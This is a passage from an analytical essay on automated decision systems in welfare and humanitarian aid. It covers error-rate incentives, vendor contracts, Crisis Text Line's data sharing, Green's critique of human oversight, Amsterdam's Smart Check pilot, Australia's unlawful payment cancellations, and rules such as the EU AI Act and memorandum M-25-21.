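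Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits with $82 million in errors. Its error rate is 8.2 per cent, so it owes 10 per cent of the cost, or $100 million. It then refuses benefits to a group of families with irregular wages who had received $50 million, including $8 million in overpayments. Benefits fall to $950 million and errors to $74 million, which lowers the error rate to 7.8 per cent and the state's share of the cost to 5 per cent, or $47.5 million. The state saves $52.5 million, while the families lose $42 million to which they were entitled.

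A state may not lawfully refuse people because their wages are hard to calculate. But it could get a similar result by requiring more frequent forms and setting shorter deadlines, which people with irregular work are more likely to miss. Software that flags "error-prone" applications would make this easier.

Supporters of the law can reasonably argue that states had too little reason to be careful with federal money. A state can also lower its rate honestly, by hiring staff or checking wages against better data. But in October 2026 the law raises states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters, which makes honest improvement more expensive for them just before the penalties begin. Congress could keep the incentive and remove much of the danger by including wrongful denials in the rate.

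### Vendor fees and trade secrets

Companies that sell these systems respond to how agencies pay them. Suppose a contractor gets $100 for each wrong payment it stops, spends $20 on each stop, and pays no penalty for stopping a correct payment. It profits if more than one in five of its stops is right. But if a wrongful stop does nine times as much harm as a correct stop does good, the agency should require at least nine in ten to be right. The contractor can therefore follow its contract and still harm the people the agency serves.

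Charging the contractor for mistakes can close this gap. If the charge is $700 for each wrongful stop and 90 of 100 stops are right, the contractor earns $9,000, pays $7,000 in charges and spends $2,000 on the work, so it breaks even at 90% accuracy. This works only if somebody finds the mistakes, including those that nobody appeals. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses part of this idea for the contractors who audit hospital bills. They earn a percentage of the overpayments and underpayments they find, and return their fee if an overpayment finding is overturned on appeal.

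A fixed fee does not reward the vendor for refusals, but it may leave the vendor little reason to fix faults after delivery. Vendors can also fairly object to unlimited charges for mistakes caused by the agency's data or by a rule the agency chose.

Keeping software secret protects the vendor's investment and sometimes keeps fraudsters from learning what to avoid, but it can also prevent the agency's own staff from finding faults. Stewart discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, despite serious concern about its opacity and although Loomis could not check his own score. In an American hiring case, however, regulators could show age discrimination from the pattern of a program's results. An agency that buys secret software can therefore still reveal some faults by publishing outcomes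 for different groups. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on access to the code, the test results and the data.

### Aid after the funding cuts

Aid agencies make the strongest efficiency argument, because they lost so much money so quickly. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and closed the agency. UN humanitarian appeals for that year received about $12 billion, the least in a decade, and reached 25 million fewer people than in 2024. For 2026 the UN asked for $33 billion, but prioritised a $23 billion plan for 87 million people.

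Annan (2026) argues for using AI in humanitarian work in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*. She leads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large relief organisation, and writes that aid has shrunk by 25 per cent since 2024 while almost 260 million people need assistance. The IRC's AI mentor for teachers works through WhatsApp and should reach nearly a million Nigerian children by the end of 2026, at an estimated $0.20 per child. Another tool, which uses satellite images to find children whom census records missed, could lower the cost of vaccinating each child by 25 per cent and find 10 to 20 per cent more children.

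The vaccination figures are hoped-for results, since the pilots in Somalia haven't started. The $0.20 is the IRC's cost of reaching a child through her teacher, and it doesn't measure how much she learns. Still, a tool that costs so little needs only a small benefit to be worthwhile, and a child missing from the census can't get a vaccine under the old method either.

The IRC has better evidence for a cautious use of AI in Signpost, its information service for people in crisis. For six months, staff in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya scored an AI assistant's answers for safety and suitability. The share that passed rose from 52 to 77 per cent, and staff reported working about 70 per cent faster. Because almost a quarter of the answers still failed, the IRC had a person check every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. This resembles the third row of the thought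 experiment, in which an agency gives up some of the saving to protect people from errors. The scores do not measure how many bad answers staff caught, and the IRC would need to know that before relying on staff checks as a safeguard.

Efficiency cannot replace most of the money lost to cuts. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year, with $15 million going to administration and $85 million to aid. If its budget is cut by 25 per cent and the proportions stay the same, aid falls to $63.75 million. If AI then halves the cost of administration, the agency saves about $5.6 million, roughly a quarter of what its recipients lost. That could still feed many families, but a donor who cites AI as a reason to give less would be overestimating how much it can save.

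### Palantir and Google

Few aid agencies can build large data systems, so they depend on companies. In 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American data analysis company that also works for armed forces, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities. WFP said an early project to choose and transport food more cheaply had already saved more than $30 million. If WFP kept the savings in its food budget, hungry people benefited.

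Dozens of rights groups and data experts objected that the partnership could expose vulnerable people and damage trust in WFP. The agency replied that it kept control of its data, that Palantir would not receive information identifying recipients, and that the company could not use the data for its own commercial benefit. Those limits answer the most serious privacy worry if WFP can enforce them and the data is kept secure. WFP's Gaza register was breached in 2026, though nobody has linked that breach to Palantir.

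Neutrality is harder to protect by contract. A family in a war zone may refuse to register if it believes that a company working for one of the armies helps to run the aid programme. Even if the belief is wrong, it can keep people away from food. WFP could answer that every large supplier has customers that someone distrusts, and that refusing to use any of these suppliers would make its logistics worse. That is a fair reason to use such a company for lorries and warehouses, but a weak reason to have it register people.

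After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, worked with Google and used its mapping tool to find neighbourhoods that were both poor and badly damaged. The charity then offered $700 payments through an app that many SNAP recipients use to check their balance. People got money quickly without filling in a long form, but the programme could not reach poor families who lacked the app.

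Free or discounted help can also end when a company's priorities change. Google published estimates of flu activity for years, then stopped in 2015. A charity that has let its own mapping staff go may struggle to replace a donated tool during a hurricane season. It can reduce the risk by keeping its data in a format that other software can read and by practising a slower method that it could run alone. Both precautions cost money, which reduces the saving from a free tool.

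### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers text with people in distress, including people who are thinking about suicide. Its software ranks waiting texters by risk so that those in the greatest danger get an answer first. The ranking uses texters' messages to help them or others in the same queue.

The charity also founded and partly owned Loris, a company that sold customer service software, and gave it anonymised data from crisis conversations. Politico described the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and volunteers and privacy experts criticised it. Three days later Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

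In its defence, the charity said that it had removed identifying details, that its terms of service disclosed the practice, and that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020. It hoped Loris would spread more humane ways of talking to people and raise money for its free service, which had to ask donors for funding every year. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, later explained that she had supported the arrangement partly because the charity needed a steady income, but she had come to think the decision was wrong.

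The commercial purpose alone does not settle whether using the data was wrong. If Loris had paid to train 100 more volunteers, texters as a group might have benefited. Loris could also use the data without any texter losing a place in the queue, so these texters were unlike the 40 people who lose their food. The main objection concerns consent. Someone who texts because she is afraid she may harm herself will not study a link to the terms of service. It is reasonable to assume she accepts what the charity must do to answer her safely, but that does not include improving a company's customer service.

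Anonymisation reduces the risk to her, but it is not a substitute for that agreement. It may also fail if a message describes an unusual event that a relative would recognise. And if people believe that a company may read their messages, some will not write. The charity's accounts would include any income from Loris but not this loss.

Crisis Text Line could have waited a few weeks, until former texters were safe, and then asked for permission to use their conversations for a specific commercial purpose. Few might have agreed, which would have made the data worth less. Donations or public funding would have avoided the problem, but a charity that can't get either may have to answer fewer people.

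## Who answers for the system: approval, audit and responsibility

Crisis Text Line's leaders had agreed to share texters' data with a company, and volunteers could not have prevented this by handling each conversation well. Caseworkers are in a similar position when a minister or manager has chosen a faulty system. Institutional oversight means controlling the system itself through approval before use, testing, audit, publication and outside review, rather than reviewing single cases. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should make institutional oversight their main safeguard.

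### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The argument has four steps:

- Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
- People cannot reliably do what this condition asks of them.
- The condition therefore makes faulty systems look safe and leaves front-line staff with the blame.
- Agencies should instead have to justify a system, and win public approval for it, before they use it.

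Green supports the first step with 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The sample isn't representative, because ten of the documents concern risk scores in American criminal courts and Allegheny County's screening tool, which Green picked because they were controversial. But it is enough to show that the condition is common.

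For the second step, he cites experiments in which people misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. London police thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Of the usual remedies, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

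Green also gives a general reason to expect human oversight to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is less convincing when reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. Green mentions their success only briefly, and the favourable trials in Colorado and Northampton County came after his paper. The evidence now supports a weaker premise, that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will catch mistakes. This is still enough to support much of his proposal, which puts the burden of proof on the agency.

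In the first part of the third step, Green argues that if officials would not trust a system without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is too strict for software that only chooses which cases a person should look at. Most bags that set off an airport scanner are harmless, but that is not a reason to remove the scanner. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances can also be useful, as long as staff check its flags well and quickly. Green's rule fits systems that recommend an outcome, such as a refusal or a prison sentence.

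His criticism of *State v. Loomis* shows why. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS risk scores on condition that they did not determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, somebody has to show that the changes are improvements. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that defends a doubtful score as "only advice".

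Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". Green gives several such examples, but he doesn't compare governments that require human oversight with governments that don't. Nobody knows, therefore, how many faulty systems the requirement has helped to justify. Robodebt and MiDAS show that governments also adopt faulty systems after removing most of the human review.

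### What an agency would have to prove

Green proposes that an agency first write a report justifying the system. He would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
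|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The left column of the table covers tasks like adding up a pensioner's contribution years, and the right column covers tasks like deciding how much home care a dying woman needs. Many decisions involve both kinds of task. For example, a benefits office might let software calculate a family's income but have a person decide whether to count a gift from an uncle.

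If staff are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together before launch, first in cheap experiments with members of the public and then with its own staff. After launch, it would keep recording how staff respond to the algorithm's advice, including whether their overrides differ by race. In 2022, Green found no policy that required such tests before use.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses each proposal at an open meeting. For national agencies he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded.

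Public approval has weaknesses that Green largely leaves aside. A Cabinet committee of elected politicians approved Robodebt based on a document that left out the legal problem. Seattle's fire department did not put its call-sorting software through the review required by the city's surveillance technology ordinance. The surveys in Britain and America also suggest that voters who have never claimed a benefit may accept a system that claimants would reject. An approving body therefore needs accurate test results, a way to hear from claimants separately, and the power to stop a system that skipped the approval process.

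Approval also can't replace the review of single cases. Suppose an agency wins approval for software that decides 970 of every 1,000 claims correctly. The approval doesn't help the other 30 people, and only someone who looks at their files can help them in time. Reviewers' overrides also show the agency which rules to fix. If nobody acted on the overrides, reviewers would keep correcting the same mistake one family at a time. Green accepts part of this, since he only wants agencies to prove that people's involvement in decisions helps, not to end it.

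### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what Green recommends. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally than its caseworkers did. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw got unusually full access to the project and published an account of it in 2025.

The model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics of an application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how much each characteristic added to a score.

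Although the model left out nationality, in the first tests it still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers then reweighted the cases in the training data, and the difference shrank enough for the city to go ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. Its members feared discrimination and objected to treating people who ask for help as possible cheats. Better bias statistics could address only the first concern. The city had consulted claimants but given them no veto, and it went ahead despite the council's opposition.

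The pilot covered about 1,600 applications over three months. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It sent more applications to investigators than the old process, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

The change in who was wrongly flagged may have several causes. The model was trained on past investigations, and the people officials chose to investigate differ from applicants in general. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose 800 women and 800 men make honest applications, and the model flags 10 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men. The gap is two percentage points, but the margin of error is almost three, so a pilot of this size can't reliably detect modest differences.

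The pilot still gave the city a good reason to stop, because the model had failed at its main purpose as well as on fairness. A model that leads to more investigations without finding more errors is not worth using, even though the caseworkers the city went back to are also biased, as supporters of such models can point out.

The city could have learned much of this without exposing applicants to the model. In a *shadow test*, software scores real applications while staff decide them as usual, without seeing the scores. The city could then have compared the scores with the staff's decisions. A shadow test can't show how staff would react to the scores, so the city might still have needed a small live pilot, but only if the model had passed the shadow test.

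### When the law changed and the software did not

Approval happens once, but laws, data and software keep changing. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, unemployed people who repeatedly miss required appointments or job applications without a valid reason enter a penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

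Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The cancellations nevertheless went on as before, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

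Staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided in each case whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. When they recorded that she had none, the software immediately cancelled her payment. Neither the staff nor the software dealt with the new question, so having a human in the process didn't make the decision lawful.

Several groups of officials could have noticed the problem. The employment department, DEWR, had proposed the change and thought it merely described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting about its questions as "critically important". After the meeting it raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman any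 record of how it had reached its view.

Both agencies also ran quality checks. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia looked for decisions without a legal basis, but its staff believed the decisions at issue had one. An audit that starts from an agency's own reading of the law will miss a mistake in that reading. Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter.

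DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations only in July. It made no public announcement at the time and told the Ombudsman in late November. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR may not have had to stop at the first warning, but thought it knew enough to stop once it had the draft. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

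A rough calculation supports an earlier pause. There were 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month, so about 360 came after the first warning if they were evenly spread. The people DEWR later repaid received an average of about A$1,445. If the cancellations had turned out to be lawful, pausing them in September 2023 would have put about A$520,000 of public money at risk. That is a small sum for a government, while each person stood to lose four weeks' income.

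The cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them but only 16 per cent of those using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). DEWR recommended compensation for about two-thirds of the 964. The Ombudsman found the repayment process unfair because the others had to find old evidence to correct the government's own mistake. Only 54 of them had sent more information. By December 2025, 604 people had got money back.

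He also criticised DEWR's supervision of the private companies that set job seekers' tasks and issue many of the early demerits. A government still has to check whether the decisions it contracts out are right. Officials overturned a high proportion of these companies' decisions, but DEWR's enforcement against the companies did not seem to match that rate.

In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in new funding for repairs, largely for human decision-makers. More staff will help only if someone tells them what the law requires them to decide. DEWR has since paused other penalties. According to Shepparton News, its secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that restoring them lawfully would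 take an extended period because IT systems, procedures and training all need changes. Job seekers still have to meet their obligations during the pause.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for the human equivalent in an automated system. The person nearest to the failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

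One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. Much of the early criticism fell on them, though they had not designed the misleading light.

Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy" although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators were probably careless, but the chief had decided to use a system with that error rate, and disciplining two officers did not change it.

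It can be fair to blame the person who confirmed an automated decision. A caseworker who has plenty of time, sees a payslip that contradicts the software and confirms the refusal anyway has done something wrong. A caseworker is in a moral crumple zone if the agency blames her for more than she could have known or changed.

People's feelings of responsibility may not match this distinction well. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or only one of them available. Participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

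Participants with a single option felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less as if they had caused the crash than the other participants did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Restricting the choice improved decisions only when it left a single option. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

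The results are less clear about whether people shift the blame to the machine. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that judgements about the AI did not differ between the groups, but they also report a statistically significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The participants were not professionals, and no real person could get hurt. Still, the experiment suggests a risk for benefits offices. If a caseworker can choose between "confirm" and an override that her manager always rejects, she may feel fully responsible for results she can't change, and the office may find it easy to blame her.

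### Dividing responsibility for one mistake

Suppose a city uses software to recommend whether families should keep their rent support. The software adds up the wages paid in each calendar month. Someone who is paid every four weeks is paid twice in one month of the year, so the software treats her income as having doubled and recommends stopping her support. A caseworker approves the recommendation, and the family falls behind on the rent.

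Each person involved should answer for what he or she could have known and changed.

| Who | What they controlled | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | The budget and the launch date | Setting a date that left no time for tests |
| Agency head | Whether to launch, workloads and when to stop | Launching without tests and giving staff 60 files a day |
| Vendor | The design and the warnings | Knowing about four-weekly pay and mentioning it only in an appendix |
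| Caseworker | One file, for a few minutes | Ignoring evidence that she saw and had time to act on |

Suppose the fault produces 400 wrong recommendations a year and 20 caseworkers share them equally. On average they catch 30 per cent, so 280 families lose their support. Replacing a caseworker who catches none of her 20 with an average colleague would protect six of those families, while correcting the calculation would protect all 280. The agency may still have good reason to deal with the careless caseworker, but it should also correct the calculation.

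Holding one of these people responsible does not make the others less responsible. The vendor's silence does not lessen the agency's failure to test, and the minister can't excuse himself by pointing out that the caseworker could have stopped the refusal. Their responsibilities can also change over time. If the agency hears about the fault in March and is still stopping payments in July, it becomes responsible for a new wrong, as DEWR did.

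A family that wrongly loses support should not have to work out who made the mistake. The agency owes them the money, so it should first restore their support and pay for the damage, then argue with the vendor about the contract. It also helps if, before launch, the agency names one senior official who can switch the system off and has to explain publicly why it is still running. Otherwise each group can assume that another has checked the problem, as lawyers and policy staff did at Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR).

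### What algorithm registers leave out

Some Dutch cities and government bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that citizens, journalists and supervisors can keep a check on them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a tool that applies the rules for welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The researchers worked with four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

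In the entry, the city lists Avola's data sources and legal basis, explains how to complain and stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. It doesn't tell citizens about the conditions in which caseworkers decide. One participant suggested that caseworkers may be short of time, and pointed out that if they depart from Avola's advice, they may have to write a justification, which quality controllers then check.

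The city also reports in the register that it has assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it found, when it did the assessment or who took part. The researchers got access to the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the city did not track error rates. In answer to a question about errors, someone had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached", which the city can't know without counting them.

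An ombudsman or campaign group that wanted to challenge Avola would therefore have little information to use, even after a freedom of information request. Complaints might not reveal a pattern either, if the city handled each one separately. De Troya and colleagues describe these problems as possible scenarios, which don't show that Avola has wrongly refused anyone. Their study also covers only one entry and eight people.

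Registers can be useful even if few citizens read them. Earlier Dutch research found that having to fill one in makes officials review their systems and the risks. But auditors in Rotterdam concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was for. A claimant mostly needs to know what happened in her own case, while an ombudsman needs figures for all cases.

A better entry for professional readers could give the number of decisions each year, how many recommendations staff changed, how many appeals succeeded and how often random rechecks found mistakes. It should also give the date a lawyer last compared the software with current law. For the Targeted Compliance Framework, a date before April 2022 would have been a warning that anyone could see.

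### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act takes a step towards Green's written justification. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including those for benefits and emergency calls. The assessment must cover how the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must then report the result to a supervisory authority.

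The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public bodies to put a summary of the assessment's findings in an EU database, which would fill one of the gaps in the Dutch register. But a body only has to describe its human oversight, not prove that it works, and nobody has to approve the assessment before the system goes live. The Digital Omnibus has also postponed these duties to December 2027.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to government benefits. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and offer appeals. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that didn't meet these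 requirements.

The duty to stop makes the memorandum stricter than a register. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies also judge their own systems, and a president can withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress. The memorandum doesn't directly bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, food aid and Medicaid, so it might not cover another state system like MiDAS.

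A legal duty may have little effect if nobody enforces it, as an Australian case shows. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework for employment services, covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. By August 2025 the secretary had not issued it. DEWR said it was waiting for a government-wide framework on automated decisions, which the Attorney-General's Department was preparing after the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued the protections and revised them later. Parliament had set no deadline, and job seekers went without the protections while automated penalties continued.

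| Rule | Check before use | Outside approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assessment of effects on rights | None | Applies from December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and impact assessment | None | Agencies had until April 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Protections Framework | Quality assurance of the technology (draft) | None | Required since 2022, not issued by August 2025 |
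| Australia's government-wide framework | Not settled | Not settled | Planned |

None of the first three gives the public the vote that Green wants, but a national vote on every benefits calculator would be excessive. A parliament could require its approval only for systems that can stop or reduce someone's income, and make that approval expire after three years, for example, or whenever the relevant law changes. The agency would then have to show that the software still complies with the law, rather than wait for someone to notice an error.

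### Aid workers without rules

Aid organisations often work where no such law applies, so their internal rules matter more. In 2025 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organisation, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that works on humanitarian data, surveyed 2,539 aid workers about AI. Only 22 per cent worked under formal AI policies.

The figure may not be typical of all aid workers, since people interested in AI are more likely to answer such a survey. Having a policy also doesn't prove that staff follow it, and an organisation without one may still control its main systems well. The greater danger is probably informal use. A worker in a flooded district might paste a list of families into a chatbot and ask it to rank them by need. Nobody would have tested the ranking or recorded that a machine produced it, and a family at the bottom would have no way to object.

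A small charity could prevent much of this with a page of rules. It could forbid staff to enter names or locations into outside tools, require a manager's approval before any tool ranks or excludes people, and name someone to call when a result looks wrong. It should also tell staff what to do if that person doesn't answer, because a worker with 200 families waiting will otherwise use whatever tool is on her phone.
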